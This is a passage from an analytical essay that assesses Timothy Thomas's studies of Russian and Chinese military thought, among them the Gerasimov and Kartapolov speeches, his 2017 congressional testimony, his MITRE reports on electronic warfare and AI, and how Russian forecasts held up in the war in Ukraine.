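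Thomas's summary of the speech supports them. Gerasimov asked the academy to help develop new forms and methods, which suggests that he did not already have a doctrine. Thomas also found that the academy's own journal had printed the speech under a different title, with diagrams and tables that outside analysts did not seem to have examined. He concluded that most of them had read only the newspaper version, which he had cited himself in the monograph a year earlier.

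One of the diagrams contains the speech's best-known number, a ratio of four nonmilitary measures to one military measure. The nonmilitary measures include economic sanctions and diplomatic pressure. Bartles explains that Western governments see these as ways to avoid war, while Russia sees them as part of war. Neither he nor Thomas explains what Gerasimov was counting, which could be the number of measures, their cost or their effect. Kartapolov later said that new-type war was 80 to 90 percent propaganda and the rest violence, a ratio of between four to one and nine to one. Without a unit, these figures show little more than what the generals thought important.

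### Whose methods?

In the monograph, Thomas called Kartapolov's view of new-type war contradictory. Russian officers say that "hybrid" war is what the West does to Russia, and Kartapolov spent much of his speech on American methods. In his account, Washington picks a victim, uses an information campaign to show that force is the only option, imposes sanctions and then seeks United Nations permission to attack. Near the end, however, he said that Russia was making full use of the features of new-type war and developing "asymmetric" methods of its own.

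He asked whether these officers were writing about the West or presenting Russia's own methods as foreign, a device Soviet writers had used. He left the question open, but thought that Russia's conduct in conflicts often matched what they attributed to the West.

Kartapolov must be describing, at least in part, both American methods and Russian plans, because he says explicitly that Russian forces will use these methods. For other writers, the resemblance between the methods they describe and Russia's own actions is weaker evidence of Russian plans than it seems, because many governments use propaganda, covert agents and local proxies. An officer who sincerely believed that Washington had organized the protests in Kyiv could also write the same article as one who was using the United States as cover for Russian plans.

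The word "hybrid" adds to the confusion. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2015 of a "new-type of warfare (a hybrid war)," treating the two terms as synonyms. The American term originally described a mixture of regular and irregular fighting, but Ofer Fridman, a scholar at King's College London, has argued that Russian writers use *gibridnaya voyna* to mean breaking up a society from within by political, economic and informational means. Thomas lists a relevant 2015 article by Vorobyev and Kiselyov, "Hybrid Operations as a New Form of Military Confrontation," but it is not one of the two he summarizes out of their fifteen articles.

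### Before Congress

When Thomas testified in March 2017, he used much of his five-minute opening statement to explain the template to the House subcommittee. He told the members that social media and cyber operations had blended the technical and psychological halves of information warfare. He also repeated the four-to-one ratio, attributing it to the Russians.

Elise Stefanik asked about Russian propaganda against NATO and the European Union. Thomas distinguished propaganda, which works on a population's emotions, from disinformation, which is meant to mislead decision-makers' reasoning. His main example was the Malaysian airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The evidence against Russia included intercepted conversations and pictures of the missile launcher leaving the area. Russian sources still kept offering new explanations, including one the day before Dutch investigators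 released their report.

Some of his other answers were weaker. When Jim Cooper asked which other countries had leaders who did not believe in objective truth, Thomas said China was probably one because it was strongly Marxist. But he also said Chinese strategists first try to see objective reality and then manipulate it, which suggests that they do believe in it. He was more careful when Jackie Speier asked what weaknesses Russia saw in the United States and how cuts to foreign aid would affect security, saying both times that he was not the right person to answer.

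Trent Franks asked how to counter Russian hybrid warfare. "I don't think Russia does hybrid war," Thomas replied, and he referred the members to Kartapolov's diagram, which he had attached to his written testimony. He called it a template of how Russia pictures a future war. Bartles had warned against using such models for prediction, citing Gerasimov's remark that each war has its own logic. Thomas also quoted that remark in his work. It fits his general account of forecasting and comparing forces, since those steps can lead to a different choice each time, but it is harder to reconcile with a diagram of successive phases.

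In a written reply to Franks, preserved in the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Thomas based his advice on that diagram:

- The first phase consists of threats, diplomatic pressure and propaganda. He thought that Russia and the United States were already in it, and that this was the best time to confront Moscow.
- In the second, Russia covertly deploys special forces, launches cyberattacks and uses new kinds of weapons. He called this the last chance to prevent open fighting.
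- The third is conventional war.

Thomas wanted the United States to oppose Russia at every phase, but he did not say how it should do so in the first. He was also inconsistent about whether troops would deter Russia. At the hearing he said that American commanders in Europe were doing "absolutely what is needed" to deter an attack across the border. In the written reply he doubted that armored brigades would deter Putin as long as Putin saw a threat to Russia's existence, because he would find some asymmetric way to threaten the United States. Both could be true if the brigades deterred only an invasion, but Thomas did not make that distinction.

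In an answer to James Langevin, Thomas said Americans needed to know what Russians meant by terms such as "information deterrence" and reflexive control before they could respond. He compared this to a basketball team practicing against its next opponent's offense and defense rather than its own.

### Officers and other readers

Thomas tried to teach this to officers directly, and in 2016 he still held both of his adjunct posts. He also belonged to two Russian organizations, the Academy of International Information and the Academy of Natural Sciences. He wrote the monograph partly for officers who would meet Russians at arms control talks and conferences. If a Russian general raised an unfamiliar concept, they could use the template to work out where it belonged.

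His audience extended beyond Russia specialists. A researcher on Latin America wrote to Military Review that several conversations with Thomas had been useful for understanding Russian influence on Cuba and, through Cuba, on Venezuela. The same year, FMSO published another of his books, *Kremlin Kontrol* (Thomas, 2017), on what its subtitle calls "Russia's political-military reality."

The letter concerned *The Evolving Nature of Russia's Way of War*, which Thomas had published in the journal's July–August 2017 issue. In it he compared Gerasimov's speech, Kartapolov's speech and the new-generation article. He acknowledged that he did not know why the term "new-generation war" had disappeared. Russian officers might have lost interest in it, or the discussion might have become classified. He urged American military centers to give new-type war equal attention, but he thought both concepts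 might be only steps toward something else, because Kartapolov had said that new weapons and methods could give rise to "other forms of warfare as well."

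## The MITRE reports, artificial intelligence and the test of Ukraine, from 2018

Thomas had moved to MITRE by late 2018. *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (Thomas, 2019) came out in January 2019, but he dated the text November 2018, and its MITRE release number is also from 2018. He signed a later foreword as "EUCOM Information Operations Domain Specialist," referring to the US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe. The undated *About Timothy Thomas* calls him an analyst at MITRE, but it is unclear whether he still works there.

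Sponsors now paid for his work. European Command sponsored his main report of 2019 and *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017* (Thomas, 2020), which FMSO listed the next year as *Russias New Way of War 2020 Chekinov Bogdanov*. In 2020 the Army's Futures and Concepts Center, which works out how the Army should fight future wars, sponsored reports on Russian military art and on China. In January 2021 it sponsored a survey of Russian methods and weapons.

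The Army had its own plans to test against Russian ideas, so *Advanced Weaponry and Russian Military Art of War* (Thomas, 2020) lists implications for multi-domain operations, the Army's concept for combining attacks on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Some of these implications go well beyond the evidence. For example, two Russian commentators suggested in 2015 that Moscow station a task force off the American coast. Thomas wrote that this "clearly implies" a possible force in Cuba, with armed drones or cruise missiles hidden in hangars. Both men would have fallen into the lowest group in the system Thomas had used in 2016 to sort authors by influence.

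### *Russian Military Thought*

Thomas assembled the main report of 2019, *Russian Military Thought* (Thomas, 2019), from papers that MITRE had cleared separately. After an introduction, four chapters cover what he considered the building blocks: the Soviet inheritance, military art, reflexive control and asymmetric operations, which target a stronger enemy's weak spot. Six more apply these ideas to command and control, cyber operations, undersea cables and satellites, the definition of war, forecasts of future war, and Gerasimov's speeches. The twelfth chapter draws conclusions and compares military thinking with the Kremlin's.

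Thomas wrote the report to stop Western analysts from mirror-imaging. He named three concepts that they often transferred to Russia: hybrid war, "grey zone" operations, and anti-access/area denial (A2/AD). Grey zone operations are hostile acts that stay below the level of open war. A2/AD means using long-range missiles and air defenses to keep an enemy out of a region or limit what he can do there. Thomas granted that these concepts were valuable in themselves but thought they hid the direction of Russian thinking.

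The term A2/AD illustrates his point. An analyst who has it in mind will draw circles on a map to mark the range of Russian missiles. But Russian officers also planned to break the enemy's system of command, which Thomas judged to be "as important as A2AD" to them. To see that, the analyst also has to count jammers and ask how his own headquarters would cope. Thomas still used the Western term himself, and the title of his chapter on the subject includes "Russia's A2AD Concept."

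Thomas presented the report as the first focused study of its subject since *Soviet Military Thinking*, an edited book published in 1981. This is true only if "focused" is read narrowly. Harriet Fast Scott and William Scott's *Soviet Military Doctrine*, published in 1988, covers much of the same subject, and Thomas praised it in his 2020 *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry*. His own books had also covered a good deal of it.

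The chapter on the Soviet inheritance is based on two Russian books, from 1980 and 1991. Thomas had a translation of part of the 1980 book, which Francis Sullivan, a student at Garmisch, made for a research report in 1983. The book describes a dispute in the 1920s over whether the next war would be one of annihilation, which ends quickly in the destruction of the enemy's forces, or of attrition. Thomas puts the strategist Aleksandr Svechin on the side of annihilation, although Svechin is known for arguing that the Soviet Union should prepare for attrition. Thomas also suggested that Russians now associated attrition mostly with propaganda and other nonmilitary methods, which looked like a serious misreading after 2022.

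The 1991 book praises creative thinking and calculated risk, and Thomas found the same themes in recent speeches and articles. Gerasimov wanted commanders to make unconventional decisions. Gareev called "templating" the greatest enemy of military art, which for Russians covers strategy, operational art and tactics as well as a commander's skill in using them. Thomas concluded from such statements that Russia's academies, journals and leaders had turned the country toward "advanced and independent thought."

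But generals often call for initiative because they do not see enough of it. A 2012 *Red Star* article that Thomas cites complained that "reproductive" learning dominated, meaning that students repeated what they had memorized. He also describes a 2018 code of conduct that told officers how to dress and speak to subordinates, and declared social networks taboo. These sources are better evidence of what the General Staff wanted to change than of how Russian officers would behave in combat.

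Thomas was not consistent about it either. In October 2020 he told American planners there would be no "set play" to prepare for, because Russia did not stereotype its operations. But in July he had noted that Russian theorists kept naming types of war, which implied some stereotyping. He made a similar remark about two strategies Gerasimov announced in 2019. One, "active defense," calls for neutralizing threats before they materialize. The other, "limited actions," means sending a self-sufficient force abroad, as Russia did in Syria.

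The chapter on the definition of war covers a debate in Russian military journals, from January to the summer of 2017, about whether nonmilitary measures such as cyberattacks could amount to war or only armed force could. The organizers had planned to sum up the results in August but never published a summary. Thomas suspected that the Defense Ministry was keeping its conclusions to itself, though the participants may not have agreed on any.

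### Disorganizing the enemy

In Russian military writing, disorganizing an enemy means breaking his control over his forces. Headquarters lose touch with their units, weapons stop receiving the data they need, and the parts of the force can no longer work together. The methods include jamming, cyberattacks and the shelling of command posts. Thomas thought Western writers often overlooked the idea.

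Electronic warfare troops do much of the work. A 2017 article in *Military Thought* lists a "disorganization plan" against the enemy as one of their two main planning documents. Major General Yuriy Lastochkin, who headed them, said in 2018 that they would soon be able to decide the outcome of any operation, though he was promoting his own branch.

In 2019 four Russian authors proposed a way to calculate the effect. Planners first work out the real strength of an enemy formation, then lower that figure according to how badly they expect to damage its control, which they may disrupt, upset or disable completely. If a formation has a strength of 100 and losing control would reduce its effectiveness by 40 percent, the planners count it as 60. The correlation of forces improves even if no tanks are destroyed. The result depends heavily on the enemy, because troops who are used to acting without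 orders lose much less effectiveness when their radios fail.

Another article from 2019 lists twelve forms of electronic warfare. A "radio blockade" cuts encircled troops off from the outside, and "radio-electronic disinformation" creates false targets. A "psychological strike" uses microwaves, light and sound against soldiers' senses, much like the weapons that had worried Thomas in "The Mind Has No Firewall."

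Thomas called disorganization a "most important new element" of military art, but the idea was older than the equipment. The 1991 book already describes each side trying to disorganize the other, and Thomas had heard Russian scientists discuss disorganization at conferences in Moscow in 1995.

A related development was the reconnaissance-fire system, which shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. An Orlan drone spots the target, the Strelets communication system sends the coordinates to the artillery's control center, and the guns fire. Thomas reports that Russians believed this had improved fire missions threefold, which could refer to speed, accuracy or something else. *Russia's Conduct of War* (Thomas, 2021) devotes a part to such systems.

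The chapter on military art lists 32 new weapons and tactics from 2016 to early 2019. Many involve drones or electronic warfare. Others include a fabric "invisibility cloak" that hides equipment from sensors, and research into breathing liquid. Thomas took most of them from Russian newspapers, news agencies and the Defense Ministry, and he acknowledged that many were experimental. Even so, he concluded that skill and knowledge were replacing the need for large numbers of troops.

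Such a list has to be read more cautiously than an article in *Military Thought*, because a ministry that announces a new weapon in a newspaper also wants to impress foreigners and please its own public. The fake Soviet missiles that Thomas had written about in 2004 were meant to impress foreigners. The 2019 list doesn't separate weapons that troops were using from those that existed mainly in press releases.

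### China again

*The Chinese Way of War* (Thomas, 2020) returned to the subject of his earlier books. Thomas sorted more than 400 article titles from the journal *China Military Science* by the president in office, from Jiang Zemin to Xi Jinping. For 1999 to 2003 he counted 21 articles on "high-tech local war," three on "active defense" and one on "People's War," Mao's idea of mobilizing the whole population. He inferred that the PLA had shifted its attention from traditional themes to winning a modern conflict. Counting titles is a quick way to find such a shift, but it measures only what the editors chose to print.

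He thought the PLA's most important concept was *shi*, or strategic advantage, which it sought in diplomacy and trade as well as on the battlefield. He also warned about stratagems such as "appear weak when strong." When a Chinese government white paper of 2019 said that the PLA was only now completing its mechanization, Thomas called this "a total fabrication." The white paper may have understated the PLA's progress, but analysts who treat every admission of weakness as a trick cannot accept any Chinese statement as evidence that the PLA has a weakness.

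Thomas was most emphatic about artificial intelligence. Chinese officers wrote of moving from "informatized" to "intelligentized" warfare, and Thomas wrote that AI was already helping to "design warfare," a phrase he repeated for emphasis. He meant that the PLA was already working out in peacetime the battlefields of future wars. He also expected the PLA to use swarms of robots on land, at sea and in the air.

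### What the Russian reports say about AI

The Russian authors in the chapters on military art and forecasting say much less about artificial intelligence, and Thomas supplies most of the general remarks himself. None of the 32 entries in his list mentions AI by name. The closest is a 2017 report in *Izvestiya* that the Defense Ministry was teaching drones to identify targets on their own. The software would calculate how likely the identification was to be correct and pass the target's coordinates to a strike system. At the end of the chapter Thomas writes that the age of AI and quantum computing "is now upon us" and will change strategy, operational art and tactics, but he doesn't explain how.

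In the paper on forecasting, Thomas discusses a 2017 article by V. V. Kruglov and V. I. Yakupov, who thought forecasting was difficult partly because knowledge advances unevenly, so nobody can tell which country will make which discovery. Thomas observes that they did not mention AI or quantum computing, which "may double forecasting difficulties." He gives no way to measure the difficulty, so the remark is best taken as a warning.

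In 2015 Chekinov and Bogdanov expected "artificial intellect" to influence how armies fight, along with robots and computerized command. The journalist Aleksandr Golts wrote in 2019 that AI was one of the technologies drawing the Defense Ministry closer to civilian companies. The most concrete example of a computer helping commanders is a modeling system that Thomas described in October 2020 without calling it AI. It predicts both sides' losses and the speed of an advance, ranks alternative plans and supposedly makes decisions three to five times faster. By January 2021 Thomas was giving AI and quantum technology their own part of *Russia's Conduct of War*.

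Thomas came closest to stating a view on the dangers of AI in July 2020. He wrote that the only remaining safeguards against Armageddon were the minds of the people in charge, "currently at least, until robotics take over." His example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches, and Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. Thomas did not go on to propose a rule or treaty to keep people in control, and he left the passage out of the introduction to the October edition.

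### Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues wrote in *Russia's Next Top General* (2026) that Russia's military lost, judged by the goals Putin set in 2022.

The attack shocked many Western analysts. According to the Wilson Center's *Victory, Defeat, and Russian Ways in War*, they had concentrated since 2014 on Russia's measures short of war, such as propaganda, cyberattacks and the use of proxies. Thomas had partly avoided this mistake. In his paper on forecasting, he noted that Gerasimov hardly mentioned nonmilitary measures in his 2018 speech but spoke three times of "comprehensive destruction" of the enemy, which Thomas found "not reassuring." Yet in 2021 Thomas was still quoting the four-to-one ratio of nonmilitary to military measures.

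Thomas and his sources expected the opening phase of a war to be decisive. In 2019 he wrote that it might last only seconds if a cyberattack destroyed the enemy's infrastructure and command. In Ukraine the opening weeks mattered a great deal, mainly because Russia failed in them. Russia tried something similar to what he had described as the invasion began. Hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used, and missiles struck air bases and air defenses. But the government stayed in Kyiv, the army kept fighting, and by early April Russian troops had withdrawn from around the capital.

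*An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022) argues that the invasion differed in concept from what Russian theorists meant by the "initial period of war", and reveals little about how Russia would fight NATO. It partly blames Putin, who had published a treatise on the nature of Ukraine in July 2021. This is a reasonable defense of the theorists, but it leaves their expectations about a war with NATO untested.

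It also points to a gap in Thomas's method, which set aside Putin's thinking, although the worst errors of 2022 may have come from Putin. In January 2019 Thomas wrote that Russian forecasts drew on direction from Putin and analysis by the military. Because outsiders could only guess at Putin's thinking, he concentrated on the military's published work.

Some of the Russian authors he cited had warned of the danger. The 1980 book explains that a country which misjudges the scale of a coming war will fight it badly. Kruglov and Yakupov wrote in 2017 that it was dangerous to start a major conflict unless success was certain. They also ruled out a large-scale war.

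The forecasts of rapid movement were the least accurate. Gareev had expected operations without continuous fronts, and Vladimir Slipchenko, a popular theorist, predicted in 2001 that large groups of ground troops would become unnecessary. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the Russian army had reorganized itself for positional war and was probably incapable of effective large-scale maneuver. Numbers of troops and vehicles still mattered. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* reports that Russia had lost 4,030 tanks by June 2025, by one open-source count. This was more than its ground forces had in service in 2021.

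A. I. Kalistratov, a less famous author, came closer when he wrote, in an article on maneuver that Thomas summarized in 2020, that moving large forces was "practically impossible" unless the enemy's air superiority had been neutralized. In Ukraine neither side controlled the air, and small drones made such movement even harder. The U.S. Army article attributes 60 to 80 percent of the casualties in 2025 to drones and finds that they prevented both armies from massing forces near the front for attacks by a battalion or more.

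Thomas was right to give drones so much space, and the link he described between drones and artillery became a normal part of the fighting. But he expected better reconnaissance to make the battlefield more "visible and controllable" for Russian commanders. Ukraine could see the battlefield too, and when both sides can spot and hit a column within minutes, neither can easily send one forward. Thomas should have anticipated this from the dialectical thinking he had found in Russian theory two decades earlier, in which every weapon provokes a countermeasure.

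Electronic warfare followed that pattern more closely. Russian jamming made some American GPS-guided munitions much less accurate. Both armies then began steering drones through fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Russia was better at disrupting particular weapons than at disorganizing Ukrainian command as a whole.

According to a summary of Thomas's paper by APAN, a US military information-sharing network, Chekinov and Bogdanov had also described attacks on infrastructure, including dams and nuclear power plants. Russia began its main campaign against the Ukrainian power grid in October 2022. The grid was the kind of target their theory described, but the attacks came nearly eight months after the opening phase, in which they were supposed to help decide the war.

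In Thomas's defense, he set out to study what Russian officers thought, not to measure how well their army would fight. Poor training, corruption and bad logistics can ruin an operation whose theory is sound, and military journals are not the best place to learn about them. This excuses him for reporting forecasts that turned out wrong, but not for his own conclusions that skill was replacing numbers and that Russia had turned toward independent thought. Those were judgments about the army itself, and he based them largely on what generals, academies and the Russian press said about it.
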